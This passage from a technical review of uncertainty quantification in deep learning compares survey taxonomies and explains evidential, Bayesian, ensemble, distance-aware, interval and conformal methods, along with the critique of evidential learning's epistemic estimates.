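Several of their examples don't fit this assignment. When a thick cloud covers the ground, more cloudy images would not show whether forest or settlement lies beneath. They define data uncertainty as the result of information lost between the world and the sample, so the cloud should count as data uncertainty, but they use it to illustrate real-world variability. In contrast, a network can learn the colour of leaves after a drought from more images. They also put motion on both sides of the division, listing it as a cause of measurement noise and later as a cause of errors under changed conditions, which they attribute to the model.

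Label noise also has more than one effect. If annotators mislabel 10% of forest images at random, a network with plenty of data learns to give forest images a 90% probability of being forest, which is data uncertainty. With only 50 images, the number of wrong labels and the learned weights both depend on luck. If the annotators label every orchard as forest, the network learns the mistake without any uncertainty. Gawlikowski and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that errors in collecting the data can cause errors in training.

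The usual predictive distribution averages over the weights of one chosen model structure, so it contains no term for the possibility that the structure is wrong. A network with two possible answers, neither of them "cow", can't label a cow correctly however many cow photographs it trains on, unless someone adds a class or lets it decline to answer.

The assignment is still a reasonable guide to remedies. Measurement noise can be reduced with a better sensor or cleaner labels, and the other sources require more data, a different network or a rule for rejecting inputs. But the assignment doesn't show how to divide the uncertainty about a single image into parts.

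### Distributional uncertainty and three classes of input

Some methods add a third part, which Gawlikowski and colleagues treat as optional. *Distributional uncertainty* is uncertainty due to a change in the kind of input. The predictive distribution then has three factors:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int\!\!\int \underbrace{p(y\mid\mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu\mid x,\theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta\mid D)}_{\text{model}}\;d\mu\,d\theta$$

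Here $\mu$ is a vector of class probabilities, such as 70% forest and 30% settlement. Read from right to left, the formula describes a series of random draws. First, one draws weights $\theta$ according to how plausible the training data $D$ make them. For the image $x$, these weights give a distribution over probability vectors, from which one draws a $\mu$. Finally, one draws the label from $\mu$. In an ordinary classifier, each setting of the weights gives exactly one $\mu$ per image, so the middle factor disappears and the formula reduces to the usual average over weights.

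The extra factor changes the meaning of "model uncertainty". In the two-part scheme, uncertainty about a photograph of a cow is model uncertainty. In the three-part scheme, it is distributional uncertainty, and model uncertainty covers only what comes from the network's design and training. Two papers that report "model uncertainty" for the same image may therefore be reporting different quantities.

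Gawlikowski and colleagues also classify uncertainty by where the input comes from:

- *In-domain* uncertainty concerns inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It can come from the model or from the data.
- *Domain-shift* uncertainty concerns inputs from a changed version of that distribution. For a network trained on cats and dogs, their example is a blurred picture of a dog.
- *Out-of-domain* uncertainty concerns inputs far from the training data, such as a bird.

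Gawlikowski et al. say that model uncertainty covers all three classes (in-domain, shifted and out-of-domain inputs), while data uncertainty covers only the in-domain class. The blurred dog is a counterexample, because it is a shifted input and blurring destroys information that no network can fully recover. The boundary between shifted and out-of-domain inputs is also a matter of degree. The three classes still give clearer practical advice than the five sources, since training on blurred pictures helps with blur, whereas an out-of-domain input such as a bird needs a network that can refuse to answer.

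### Single deterministic networks

The family of methods that needs the least computation uses one network with fixed weights and runs it once per input. Some of these methods leave the trained network unchanged and add an external component. One approach trains a second network to predict when the first will be wrong, while others estimate how densely the training data surround the new input or how strongly that input affects the network's gradients. These components don't change the predictions, so one can add several to a finished network. Distance-aware networks also belong to this family.

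Other methods change what the network outputs. Instead of one probability vector, it produces the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard second-order distribution over probability vectors. With $K$ classes it has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class and the density

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu\mid\alpha)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

The mean probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the parameters. A larger $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. If all parameters equal 1, every probability vector is equally plausible.

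*Evidential networks*, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, treat the parameters as amounts of evidence. The network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each class, with $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and the uncertainty score is $u=K/S$. The table shows three possible outputs for a network with the classes forest, settlement and water. The last two columns give the entropy decomposition for the Dirichlet distribution.

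| Evidence | Mean prediction | Score $u$ | Aleatoric part (bits) | Mutual-information term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 0, 0 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 99, 99, 99 | one third each | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.005 |
| 0, 0, 0 | one third each | 1 | 1.20 | 0.38 |

An output like the middle row should mean that the training data covered such images well and that they are ambiguous. An output like the bottom row should mean that training gave the network no basis for classifying the image. An ordinary softmax output would be the same in both cases.

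The methods vary in how they train a network to produce these differences. *Prior networks*, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, need examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. For a normal training image of a forest, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution, with perhaps 100 or 1,000 added to the parameter for forest. For an unfamiliar image, the target is the flat distribution. The loss measures the divergence between the target and the network's output.

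The direction of that divergence affects how the network represents ambiguous data. Suppose some images look identical and are labelled forest half the time and settlement the other half. The original (forward) divergence trains the network to cover two sharp peaks at opposite corners with one Dirichlet distribution, which produces a broad distribution that looks like ignorance. Malinin and Gales later reversed the divergence, which pulls the output towards a single peak at 50/50.

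Evidential networks don't need unfamiliar examples for training. They minimise the expected squared error over the Dirichlet distribution, plus a penalty that discourages evidence for several classes at once, such as a circle in a handwritten digit, which fits both 6 and 8. Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that, because of this penalty, the networks don't separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty and learn only whether they can give a certain prediction. *Posterior networks*, introduced by Charpentier and coauthors in 2020, instead estimate how densely the training examples of each class surround an input in the network's internal representation, and turn those densities into evidence.

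In 2020, Amini and coauthors adapted the evidential approach to regression. Their network has four outputs, $\gamma,\nu,\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the predicted number. The expected noise variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ and the epistemic variance is $\beta/((\alpha-1)\nu)$, so their ratio depends only on $\nu$.

### Bayesian networks

Bayesian methods train one network and, for each input, draw several sets of weights from an approximate posterior. The spread of the resulting predictions gives the model uncertainty. The methods differ in how they approximate the posterior.

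*Variational inference* starts with a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$, for example a separate bell curve for every weight. Each weight then needs a mean and a width, which doubles the number of parameters. Training adjusts them to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior. One can't measure that distance directly, because the posterior is unknown, but the following quantity is computable:

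$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first term rewards weights that explain the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The sum of $\mathcal L(q)$ and the divergence between $q$ and the posterior is constant, so raising $\mathcal L(q)$ reduces that divergence. Using a separate bell curve for each weight ignores correlations between weights. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and Gawlikowski and colleagues leave the question open.

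*Monte Carlo dropout* obtains an approximation from a network trained with dropout, which many people already use to help prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani showed that one can interpret this training as variational inference with random on/off variables. For regression, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) treats the forward passes like ensemble members and splits their variance in the usual way. The method needs almost no new code, and Gawlikowski and colleagues report that its inventors attribute its success to this.

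The *Laplace approximation* also starts from a finished network. Training has found a setting $\hat\theta$ at which the loss is lowest, at least locally. If the loss rises steeply when one changes a weight, the data determine that weight well. If it hardly rises, many other values would fit almost equally well. The method describes the loss around $\hat\theta$ by its second derivatives, which gives a bell curve over the weights:

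$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\,(H+\tau I)^{-1}\big)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $\tau$ is the strength of the prior. For a single weight with $\tau$ near zero, the standard deviation is 0.1 if the curvature is 100 and 1 if the curvature is 1.

The full matrix is too large to use for most modern networks. For a network with 25 million weights, a moderate size for image recognition, it would have about 600 trillion entries. Practitioners therefore keep only the diagonal, use compact approximations for each layer, or apply the method to the last layer alone. Gawlikowski and colleagues cite work showing that even the last-layer version reduces overconfidence in ReLU networks.

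They also cover *sampling methods*, which move through the space of weights and visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual reference standard, must process the whole dataset at every step. In 2011, Welling and Teh made sampling practical for larger datasets by adding suitable noise to ordinary small-batch training.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses separately trained networks in place of the weight settings that a Bayesian method samples, so it needs no explicit posterior. Researchers first built ensembles to improve accuracy. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and coauthors made them a standard method for estimating uncertainty, using networks that each output a prediction and an estimate of the noise in the data.

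The networks in an ensemble have to differ for the ensemble to be useful. Random starting weights and a different order of the training data were enough in their tests. *Bagging*, in which each member trains on a random resample of the data, made the uncertainty estimates worse, possibly because each resample leaves out some of the examples.

Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute the success of ensembles to the shape of the training loss, which has many separate low points, or *modes*. A typical Bayesian method explores the area around one mode, while the members of an ensemble usually reach different modes and may have different strengths and weaknesses. But the members can still give the same wrong answer, and Gawlikowski and colleagues call for training strategies that make them fail in different ways.

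Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members. Several methods reduce this:

- *Sub-ensembles* share the early layers. If these account for 80% of the network, five members need 36% of the computation of five complete networks.
- *Batch ensembles* share one large weight matrix per layer and give each member two short vectors that rescale it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each new member adds 2,000 numbers to the shared million.
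- *Distillation* trains one network to imitate the ensemble. If it learns only the average prediction, the disagreement is lost. In later versions, it learns a distribution that matches the members' individual predictions, often a Dirichlet distribution.

### Test-time augmentation

The last family varies the input instead of the network. One trained network receives several altered copies of the same image, for instance flipped, rotated or slightly stretched, and the spread of its predictions is the uncertainty estimate. The method has been most popular in medical imaging, where data are expensive and researchers already use such alterations in training.

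An alteration must leave the correct answer unchanged. A satellite image can be turned upside down because it has no natural top, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Gawlikowski and colleagues cite a study in which augmentation corrected many wrong predictions but also made many correct ones wrong. They consider it an open question which alterations capture the uncertainty and how many a task needs. It is also unclear which kind of uncertainty the spread of the predictions represents. The spread shows how sensitive one network is to small changes in the image, but another network that fits the training data just as well might give all the copies an answer different from the first network's.

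### What the methods cost

Gawlikowski and colleagues compare the four families in a table. Its "high" and "low" ratings are relative to the other families and are based on the basic idea of each family, not on measurements.

| | Single deterministic | Bayesian | Ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Nothing | Weights | Whole network | Input |
| Networks trained | 1 | 1 | Several | 1 |
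| Forward passes per prediction | 1 | Several | Several | Several |
| Computation in training | Low | High | High | Low |
| Computation at prediction | Low | High | High | High |
| Memory | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Modes explored | One | One | Several | One |
| Sensitivity to the training run | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Describes model uncertainty | No | Yes | No | No |

Some entries are too coarse. Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation need little more training than an ordinary network, and a separate table in the survey rates the training effort of the Laplace approximation as low. The low sensitivity listed for test-time augmentation is doubtful, since all its predictions depend on one trained network. "Several" passes can also mean different numbers for different methods. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which converts pretrained networks into evidential ones,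 used 3 ensemble members but 20 dropout passes in its experiments. With those settings, an ensemble takes more computation to train than dropout but less to use.

The bottom row is the most surprising, because only Bayesian methods get a "Yes". Elsewhere in the survey, Gawlikowski and colleagues write that ensembles offer "an intuitive way of representing the model uncertainty", and their diagram of the four families shows an estimate of model uncertainty for each. The row makes sense if "describes" means that the method defines an explicit probability distribution over the weights. An ensemble has only a handful of weight settings and no formula for how plausible other settings would be. Someone choosing a method from the table could easily conclude that ensembles can't estimate model uncertainty, though many people now use them for that purpose.

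The survey's evidence on performance dates from before 2022. It includes several comparisons in which ensembles did better than Monte Carlo dropout, and one in which an ensemble of only five members was the most robust method under changed conditions. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared a much wider range of methods on ImageNet in the benchmark accompanying the software package *probly*, using the same type of network throughout. When the models could decline their most uncertain cases, a single ordinary network was hard to beat, and the methods that did beat it succeeded more because of how their ensembles were built than because of the choice between distributions and credal sets. Ensembles were clearly better than the single network at detecting inputs very unlike the training data. An evidential network and a posterior network did worse than the single network at declining cases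 and were among the worst at detecting such inputs.

### Why a loss does not reward honest doubt

That weakness has a theoretical explanation. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether a network can learn to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss on labelled examples.

This kind of training works for ordinary probabilities because *proper scoring rules*, such as the logarithmic loss, have their lowest expected value when the prediction equals the true probability. If 70% of images of a certain type show forest, a network minimises its expected loss by predicting 70%. A second-order distribution has no such true value to match. The probability of forest for a given image is a fixed, unknown number, and the data contain only labels, so nobody can collect a sample of different true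 probabilities for that image to compare with the network's distribution.

Bengs and colleagues therefore set two minimum requirements. The learner's average epistemic uncertainty should fall as the number of examples grows, and it should vanish with unlimited data, leaving all the probability on the true value.

The simplest loss for a second-order prediction $Q$ averages an ordinary loss $L_1$ over the probabilities that $Q$ considers plausible. For the usual convex losses, Jensen's inequality then gives

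$$L_1\big(\mathbb E_{\mu\sim Q}[\mu],\,y\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\mu\sim Q}\big[L_1(\mu,y)\big]$$

The left side, the loss for predicting the mean with complete certainty, is never larger than the right side, the loss for keeping a spread around it. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.14 reflects reasonable doubt about the chance of heads, and its average logarithmic loss on the ten tosses is 0.664. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.05 lowers the loss to 0.616, and predicting a chance of exactly 0.7 lowers it to 0.611. A learner that minimises this loss will therefore predict with complete certainty after 10 tosses, just as it would after 10,000.

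Evidential methods try to prevent this by penalizing distributions that depart from the flat one. The user chooses the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, and Bengs and colleagues object that $\lambda$ then largely determines the reported uncertainty. Their example is a learner with perfect knowledge that a coin is fair. It gains little by concentrating its distribution at 50/50, since the tosses are unpredictable anyway, and doing so increases the penalty. The learner may therefore report a broad distribution, which looks like ignorance but means that the choice of prediction hardly matters.

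Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the penalised losses ask for. They showed that several losses with different justifications are equivalent. With a flat prior and a sufficiently flexible network, the best possible output for an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(1+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta(x)\big)$$

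where $\eta(x)$ is the vector of true class probabilities. The formula doesn't contain the number of training examples. For an image that shows forest half the time and settlement the other half, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, and with unlimited data the epistemic part should be zero. The network's target gives something else:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Target parameters | Standard deviation | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
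|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51, 51 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 6, 6 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both parts depend on $\lambda$, and neither changes as the dataset grows. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasingly large datasets of real images, test accuracy improved but the epistemic measure stayed almost constant.

Shen and colleagues also found errors in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, who had three theorems: one for the loss without a penalty, one for a penalty that is too strong and one for a penalty that is too weak. The proofs of the last two treat the entropy of a completely certain distribution as zero, but for a continuous quantity it is minus infinity. According to Shen and colleagues, correcting this shows that the theorem about weak penalties is false. The theorem about strong penalties becomes more general,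 because the uncertainty doesn't vanish for any positive $\lambda$. The argument from Jensen's inequality doesn't depend on these proofs.

The simulation in the 2022 paper is weaker support than it seems. With $\lambda=1$ and a fair coin, the entropy of the learned distribution fell steadily from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000 (a flat distribution has about 10 bits), rather than staying at a fixed target. For penalty weights of 0.1 and above, the reported entropies depend almost entirely on the ratio of the number of tosses to $\lambda$. One would expect this if the penalty applied once to the whole dataset, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. But the paper's criticism concerns a penalty that applies to every example separately and so never loses influence. The theorem and experiments of Shen and colleagues are better evidence for that case.

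Two other papers extended the criticism. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers as the 2022 paper, argued that practically no proper scoring rule exists for second-order predictions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examined 16 methods for classification, regression and counts. Six of them, mostly for regression, average the plausible predictions before computing the loss. Without a penalty, such a loss depends only on the average, so a narrow and a wide distribution that both average 70% get the same loss.

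Jürgens and colleagues also proposed a standard for judging the width. The second-order distribution for an input should match how the predictions for that input would vary across many networks, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. Evidential methods did not meet this standard. They may still rank inputs usefully, since detecting unfamiliar images only requires giving them higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

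### Replies from evidential learning

According to Shen and colleagues, evidential networks can work in practice because training makes the sum of the Dirichlet parameters large for familiar inputs, so a small sum can flag an unfamiliar one. An existing type of detector does nearly the same using the overall size of a network's scores, without any second-order distribution. This explanation fits their finding that smaller values of $\lambda$ always improved detection on CIFAR-10, since smaller values widen the gap between the sums for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

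Their remedy is to bring back uncertainty about the weights by training several networks on different subsets of the data, then distilling the networks' predictions into a single network with a Dirichlet output. The training targets for this network are probability vectors, so the objection that the data contain only labels no longer applies. Distilled networks were better than the classical evidential ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs and misclassified images, most clearly on CIFAR-100. However, the method saves computation only at prediction, because it still requires training all the original networks.

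Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the most direct defence in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They interpret evidence as imaginary observations that the network adds to a prior, and $1/\lambda$ as the weight of each observation. In terms of the three-factor integral, an evidential network fixes its weights at one value, so it leaves out model uncertainty and reports the distributional part. They show that for large $S$ the mutual-information term is approximately $(K-1)/(2S)$ nats, so the evidential score $u$ is roughly proportional to it.

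Liu and colleagues accept that this uncertainty does not go to zero with unlimited data. They give evidential learning a coherent interpretation by no longer claiming that it measures epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. Their interpretation also creates a new test, because a measure of distributional uncertainty ought to detect unfamiliar inputs. They report results comparable to or better than those of other evidential methods. The ImageNet results of Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is a low standard, although that benchmark tested two older evidential methods and not the new one. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, that the ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't depend on the prediction task, so success at detection would not establish that a method measures what the network has yet to learn.

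In recent work outside this exchange, most authors accept the criticism in some form. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites the 2022 paper for the statement that evidential methods often fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty with more data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes the general conclusion as being that these methods are unsuitable for properly quantifying epistemic uncertainty, and proposes a form of calibration for second-order predictions that could also be used to check other methods. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, still uses evidential learning but presents it as a heuristic. It combines an entropy penalty with early stopping, so that training ends before the distribution collapses to a point. The resulting signal can be useful, but its size depends on when training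 stops.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the Dirichlet output but trains it differently. The training objective comes from possibility theory, which grades the plausibility of each hypothesis without requiring the grades to add up to 1, much like Senge and coauthors' plausibility scores for the coin.

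## Abdar et al. and He et al.: sorting by technique and by source

Gawlikowski and colleagues group methods by what varies between predictions, such as the weights or the input. Someone with a noisy sensor or a small dataset still has to work out which group deals with that problem. Two other widely cited surveys organise the same methods differently.

Abdar and colleagues published *A Review of Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* in *Information Fusion* in 2021. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* that the review covers two main groups of techniques, Bayesian approximation and ensemble learning. The review presents representative models of each, along with applications and open challenges.

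In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2023) sort methods by whether they address uncertainty from the model, the data or both. They last revised the survey in December 2025, and it appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026. They object that earlier surveys mostly follow network architecture or Bayesian theory, which makes it hard to choose a method in practice. They also criticise Abdar and colleagues for not comparing the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

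That criticism seems too strong. According to Gruber and colleagues, Abdar and colleagues do list advantages and disadvantages of the most common methods. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, make the milder complaint that the review has a very large bibliography but little direct comparison. Both descriptions can be true, since a reader can't always tell which of two methods to prefer from a list of each one's advantages and disadvantages.

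The comparison by He and colleagues has the same limitation. Their tables give each method a phrase or two of "pros" and "cons", without measurements, and some entries conflict with the text. For example, they rate variational inference and the Laplace approximation as efficient for large models in a table, but say in the summary that Bayesian networks require too much computation for practical applications.

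### Three sources of model uncertainty

He and colleagues divide model uncertainty into three sources. In their notation, $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf Y$ are the training inputs and answers, $\theta$ is the set of weights, and $\mathcal M_i$ is one of several models.

| Source | Notation | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model family | Several candidates $\mathcal M_1,\dots,\mathcal M_K$ | Ensembles with different architectures or training settings |
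| Learning the parameters | A spread-out posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathbf X,\mathbf Y)$ | Bayesian networks, including Monte Carlo dropout |
| Shift between training and use | $p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$ | Gaussian processes and distance-aware networks |

The last source also includes inputs from the same distribution that happen to have few training examples nearby.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the three sources overlap. Suppose a hospital trains a network on scans of adults and a few children. For a child's scan, the few examples leave many weight settings plausible, different architectures may extrapolate differently, and the scan lies in a sparse region of the training data. If an ensemble's members disagree about the scan, their disagreement doesn't show how much each source contributed.

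*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides the same uncertainty differently, into three sources: the model family, the limited training sample, and the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, it treats the error from the model family as usually negligible for large networks. Gruber and colleagues reply that this holds only if every relevant feature is available and measured without error, which is often not the case.

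The surveys differ even more on distribution shift. He and colleagues assign it to the model, while Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, assign it to the data because it depends on the dataset chosen to represent the application. Gawlikowski and colleagues allow it to be a separate kind, distributional uncertainty. The uncertainty about a photograph from a new type of camera can therefore count as model, data or distributional uncertainty, depending on the survey.

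### Distance-aware networks

*Distance-aware networks* add what a softmax output lacks, a measure of how far the input lies from the training data. They borrow the idea from the *Gaussian process*, a method that predicts an unknown value from the values at similar inputs. A kernel function $k$ gives the similarity of two inputs, and the variance of the prediction at a new input $x$ is

$$K_{x}^{*}-\mathbf K_{x}^{\top}\,\mathbf K_n^{-1}\,\mathbf K_{x}$$

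$K_x^{*}$ is the variance before seeing any data, $\mathbf K_{x}$ contains the similarities between $x$ and the $n$ training inputs, and $\mathbf K_n$ contains those among the training inputs. With one noise-free training example and an initial variance of 1, the formula reduces to $1-k^2$. The table uses the common kernel $k=\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between $x$ and the training example.

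| Distance from the training example | Similarity | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

For a fixed kernel, the formula for the variance doesn't use the training answers. The variance therefore shows where data are missing, but it stays low where there is plenty of data, even if the model fits badly there.

Gaussian processes have two practical problems with images. First, inverting $\mathbf K_n$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or $10^{15}$ for 100,000 examples. Approximations that summarise the data with $m$ representative points reduce this to about $m^2n$, or $10^{11}$ for 1,000 points. Second, comparing raw pixels is a poor way to measure how similar two images are, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. *Deep kernel learning* therefore uses a neural network to turn each image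 into a list of features, $h(x)$, and applies the kernel to those.

But a network trained only to tell cats from dogs has no reason to keep birds apart from either. It may map a bird to almost the same features as a cat, a failure known as *feature collapse*. If the bird's features lie at a distance of 0.5 from a training cat's, the variance in the example above is only 0.22, however unusual the bird looks. To prevent this, distance-aware networks aim to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

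$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;<\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;<\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from changing the features drastically.

He and colleagues describe two ways to enforce these bounds. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer's weight matrix to limit how far it can stretch distances. By itself this gives only the upper bound, but it also gives a lower bound in the many image networks built from blocks that compute $x+g(x)$ from an input $x$. If $g$ changes by at most 0.9 times the change in $x$, the block's output changes by between 0.1 and 1.9 times the change in $x$. Across ten such blocks, the guaranteed minimum is only $0.1^{10}$, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network, although distances usually shrink much less than that. The other method is a *gradient penalty*, an extra term in the loss that constrains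 how strongly the features respond to the input. It needs more computation and doesn't strictly enforce the bounds.

The best-known methods differ mainly in how they use the features:

- *SNGP* combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer.
- *DUQ* measures the distance to a typical point for each class and uses a gradient penalty.
- *DDU* estimates how densely the training features surround the new input. It uses that density for epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty.

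All three can produce an estimate in a single pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and DDU as comparable to ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and SNGP slightly lower, but these ratings rest mainly on 2022 and 2023 papers by the methods' own developers. They also cite a 2022 study by Postels and coauthors, in which the reliability of such methods depended on architecture and training choices. A distance-aware network is still only one network, so it can't reveal disagreement between equally good networks.

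### Predicting a mean and a variance

He and colleagues define data uncertainty as the spread of $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, the distribution of answers for one fixed setting of the weights. In regression, a network can estimate it by outputting a mean and a variance and training with the Gaussian loss that Kendall and Gal used, $(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$. Suppose a network forecasts that a river will be 3 metres deep tomorrow:

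| Predicted variance $\sigma^2$ | Loss if the river is 3.5 m deep | Loss if it is 5 m deep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

A small variance gives the lowest loss when the forecast is nearly right but a very high loss when the forecast is 2 metres off. A variance of 16 is too large in both cases.

The example also shows how the model's errors end up in the estimate of data uncertainty. Suppose that on days with the same inputs, the river is 3.5 metres deep half the time and 5 metres deep the other half. The best mean is 4.25 metres and the true variance is 0.56. If the network is so simple that it can only predict 3 metres on such days, the variance that minimises the average loss is 2.13. Almost three quarters of this estimated data uncertainty comes from the wrong mean.

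A Gaussian also describes many quantities poorly. With a mean of 3 metres and a variance of 4, the central 95% of the distribution runs from −0.9 to 6.9 metres, but a river can't have a negative depth. One can instead choose another family of distributions, or a *mixture density network*, which combines several bell curves and could represent a river whose depth depends on whether someone opens a sluice gate upstream. A mixture requires more computation, and He and colleagues note that choosing a suitable distribution is hard without prior information.

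### Prediction intervals

A *prediction interval* does not require choosing a distribution. The network outputs a lower and an upper bound, and the true value should fall between them with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

One way to learn the bounds is *quantile regression*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aleatoric to Epistemic*, consider such interval methods attractive for real-time use because they need no repeated sampling. For a quantile $\tau$, the network minimises the *pinball loss*, which charges different prices for predictions that are too low and too high:

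$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For the 95% quantile, each metre by which the prediction $q$ is too low adds 0.95 to the loss, and each metre by which it is too high adds 0.05. Raising $q$ slightly lowers the loss by 0.95 per metre on days when the river is deeper than $q$ and raises it by 0.05 per metre on other days. These effects balance when the river exceeds $q$ on 5% of days. A network that outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles therefore gives a 90% interval, which need not be symmetric.

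He and colleagues concentrate on methods that optimise the interval as a whole. It should be narrow but still contain the true value often enough, and one of the loss functions they present is

$$\text{average width}+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;(1-\alpha)-\text{coverage}\big)^2$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage. Suppose the target is 90%, and the network can produce either intervals 2 metres wide that cover 80% of days or intervals 3 metres wide that cover 90%. The losses are $2+0.01\lambda$ and 3, so the wider intervals have the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is above 100. If $\lambda$ is lower, training favours the narrower intervals, which miss the target. Some newer methods instead treat coverage as a constraint, or maximise it for a fixed total width.

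A prediction interval from one network generally accounts for noise in the data but not for uncertainty about the weights. An ensemble can widen the interval to include that uncertainty. For example, if three networks give lower bounds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, the bounds have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting 1.96 standard deviations from the mean gives a new lower bound of about 0.8 metres. He and colleagues point out that this procedure has no theoretical justification because it treats the upper and lower bounds independently.

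### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

None of these losses guarantees that a 90% interval will contain 90% of new values. *Conformal prediction* can provide such a guarantee for almost any trained model. It uses a *calibration set*, which consists of examples with known answers that were not used in training.

For a classifier, one can score each calibration example by 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Suppose there are 99 calibration photographs and the target is 90%. One sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. The prediction for a new photograph is the set of classes with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives 55% to "cat", 35% to "dog" and 10% to "rabbit", the prediction is {cat, dog}.

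The guarantee follows from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad network will need large sets to reach the target.

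The key assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and new examples wouldn't change their joint probability. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this assumption fails under distribution shift. A bird that the network classifies as a cat with 99% probability gets the set {cat}, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee is also *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over all inputs. Suppose a 90% interval for river depth contains the true value on 95% of 900 ordinary days and on 45% of 100 flood days. It covers 855 plus 45 of the 1,000 days, or 90%, but it misses the true value on most flood days, when the forecast matters most.

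*Conformalized quantile regression* starts from intervals that already vary with the input. For each of 99 calibration days, a forecaster records how far the river's depth fell outside the predicted interval, using a negative number if it fell inside. If the 90th smallest value is 0.3 metres, the forecaster extends both ends of every new interval by 0.3 metres. The intervals can be wider before a flood than in a dry week, but the method still doesn't guarantee coverage on flood days alone.

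He and colleagues place conformal prediction among the methods for both data and model uncertainty. This makes sense insofar as noisy data and poor training both increase the calibration scores, but the size of a prediction set or interval doesn't show which one made it large.

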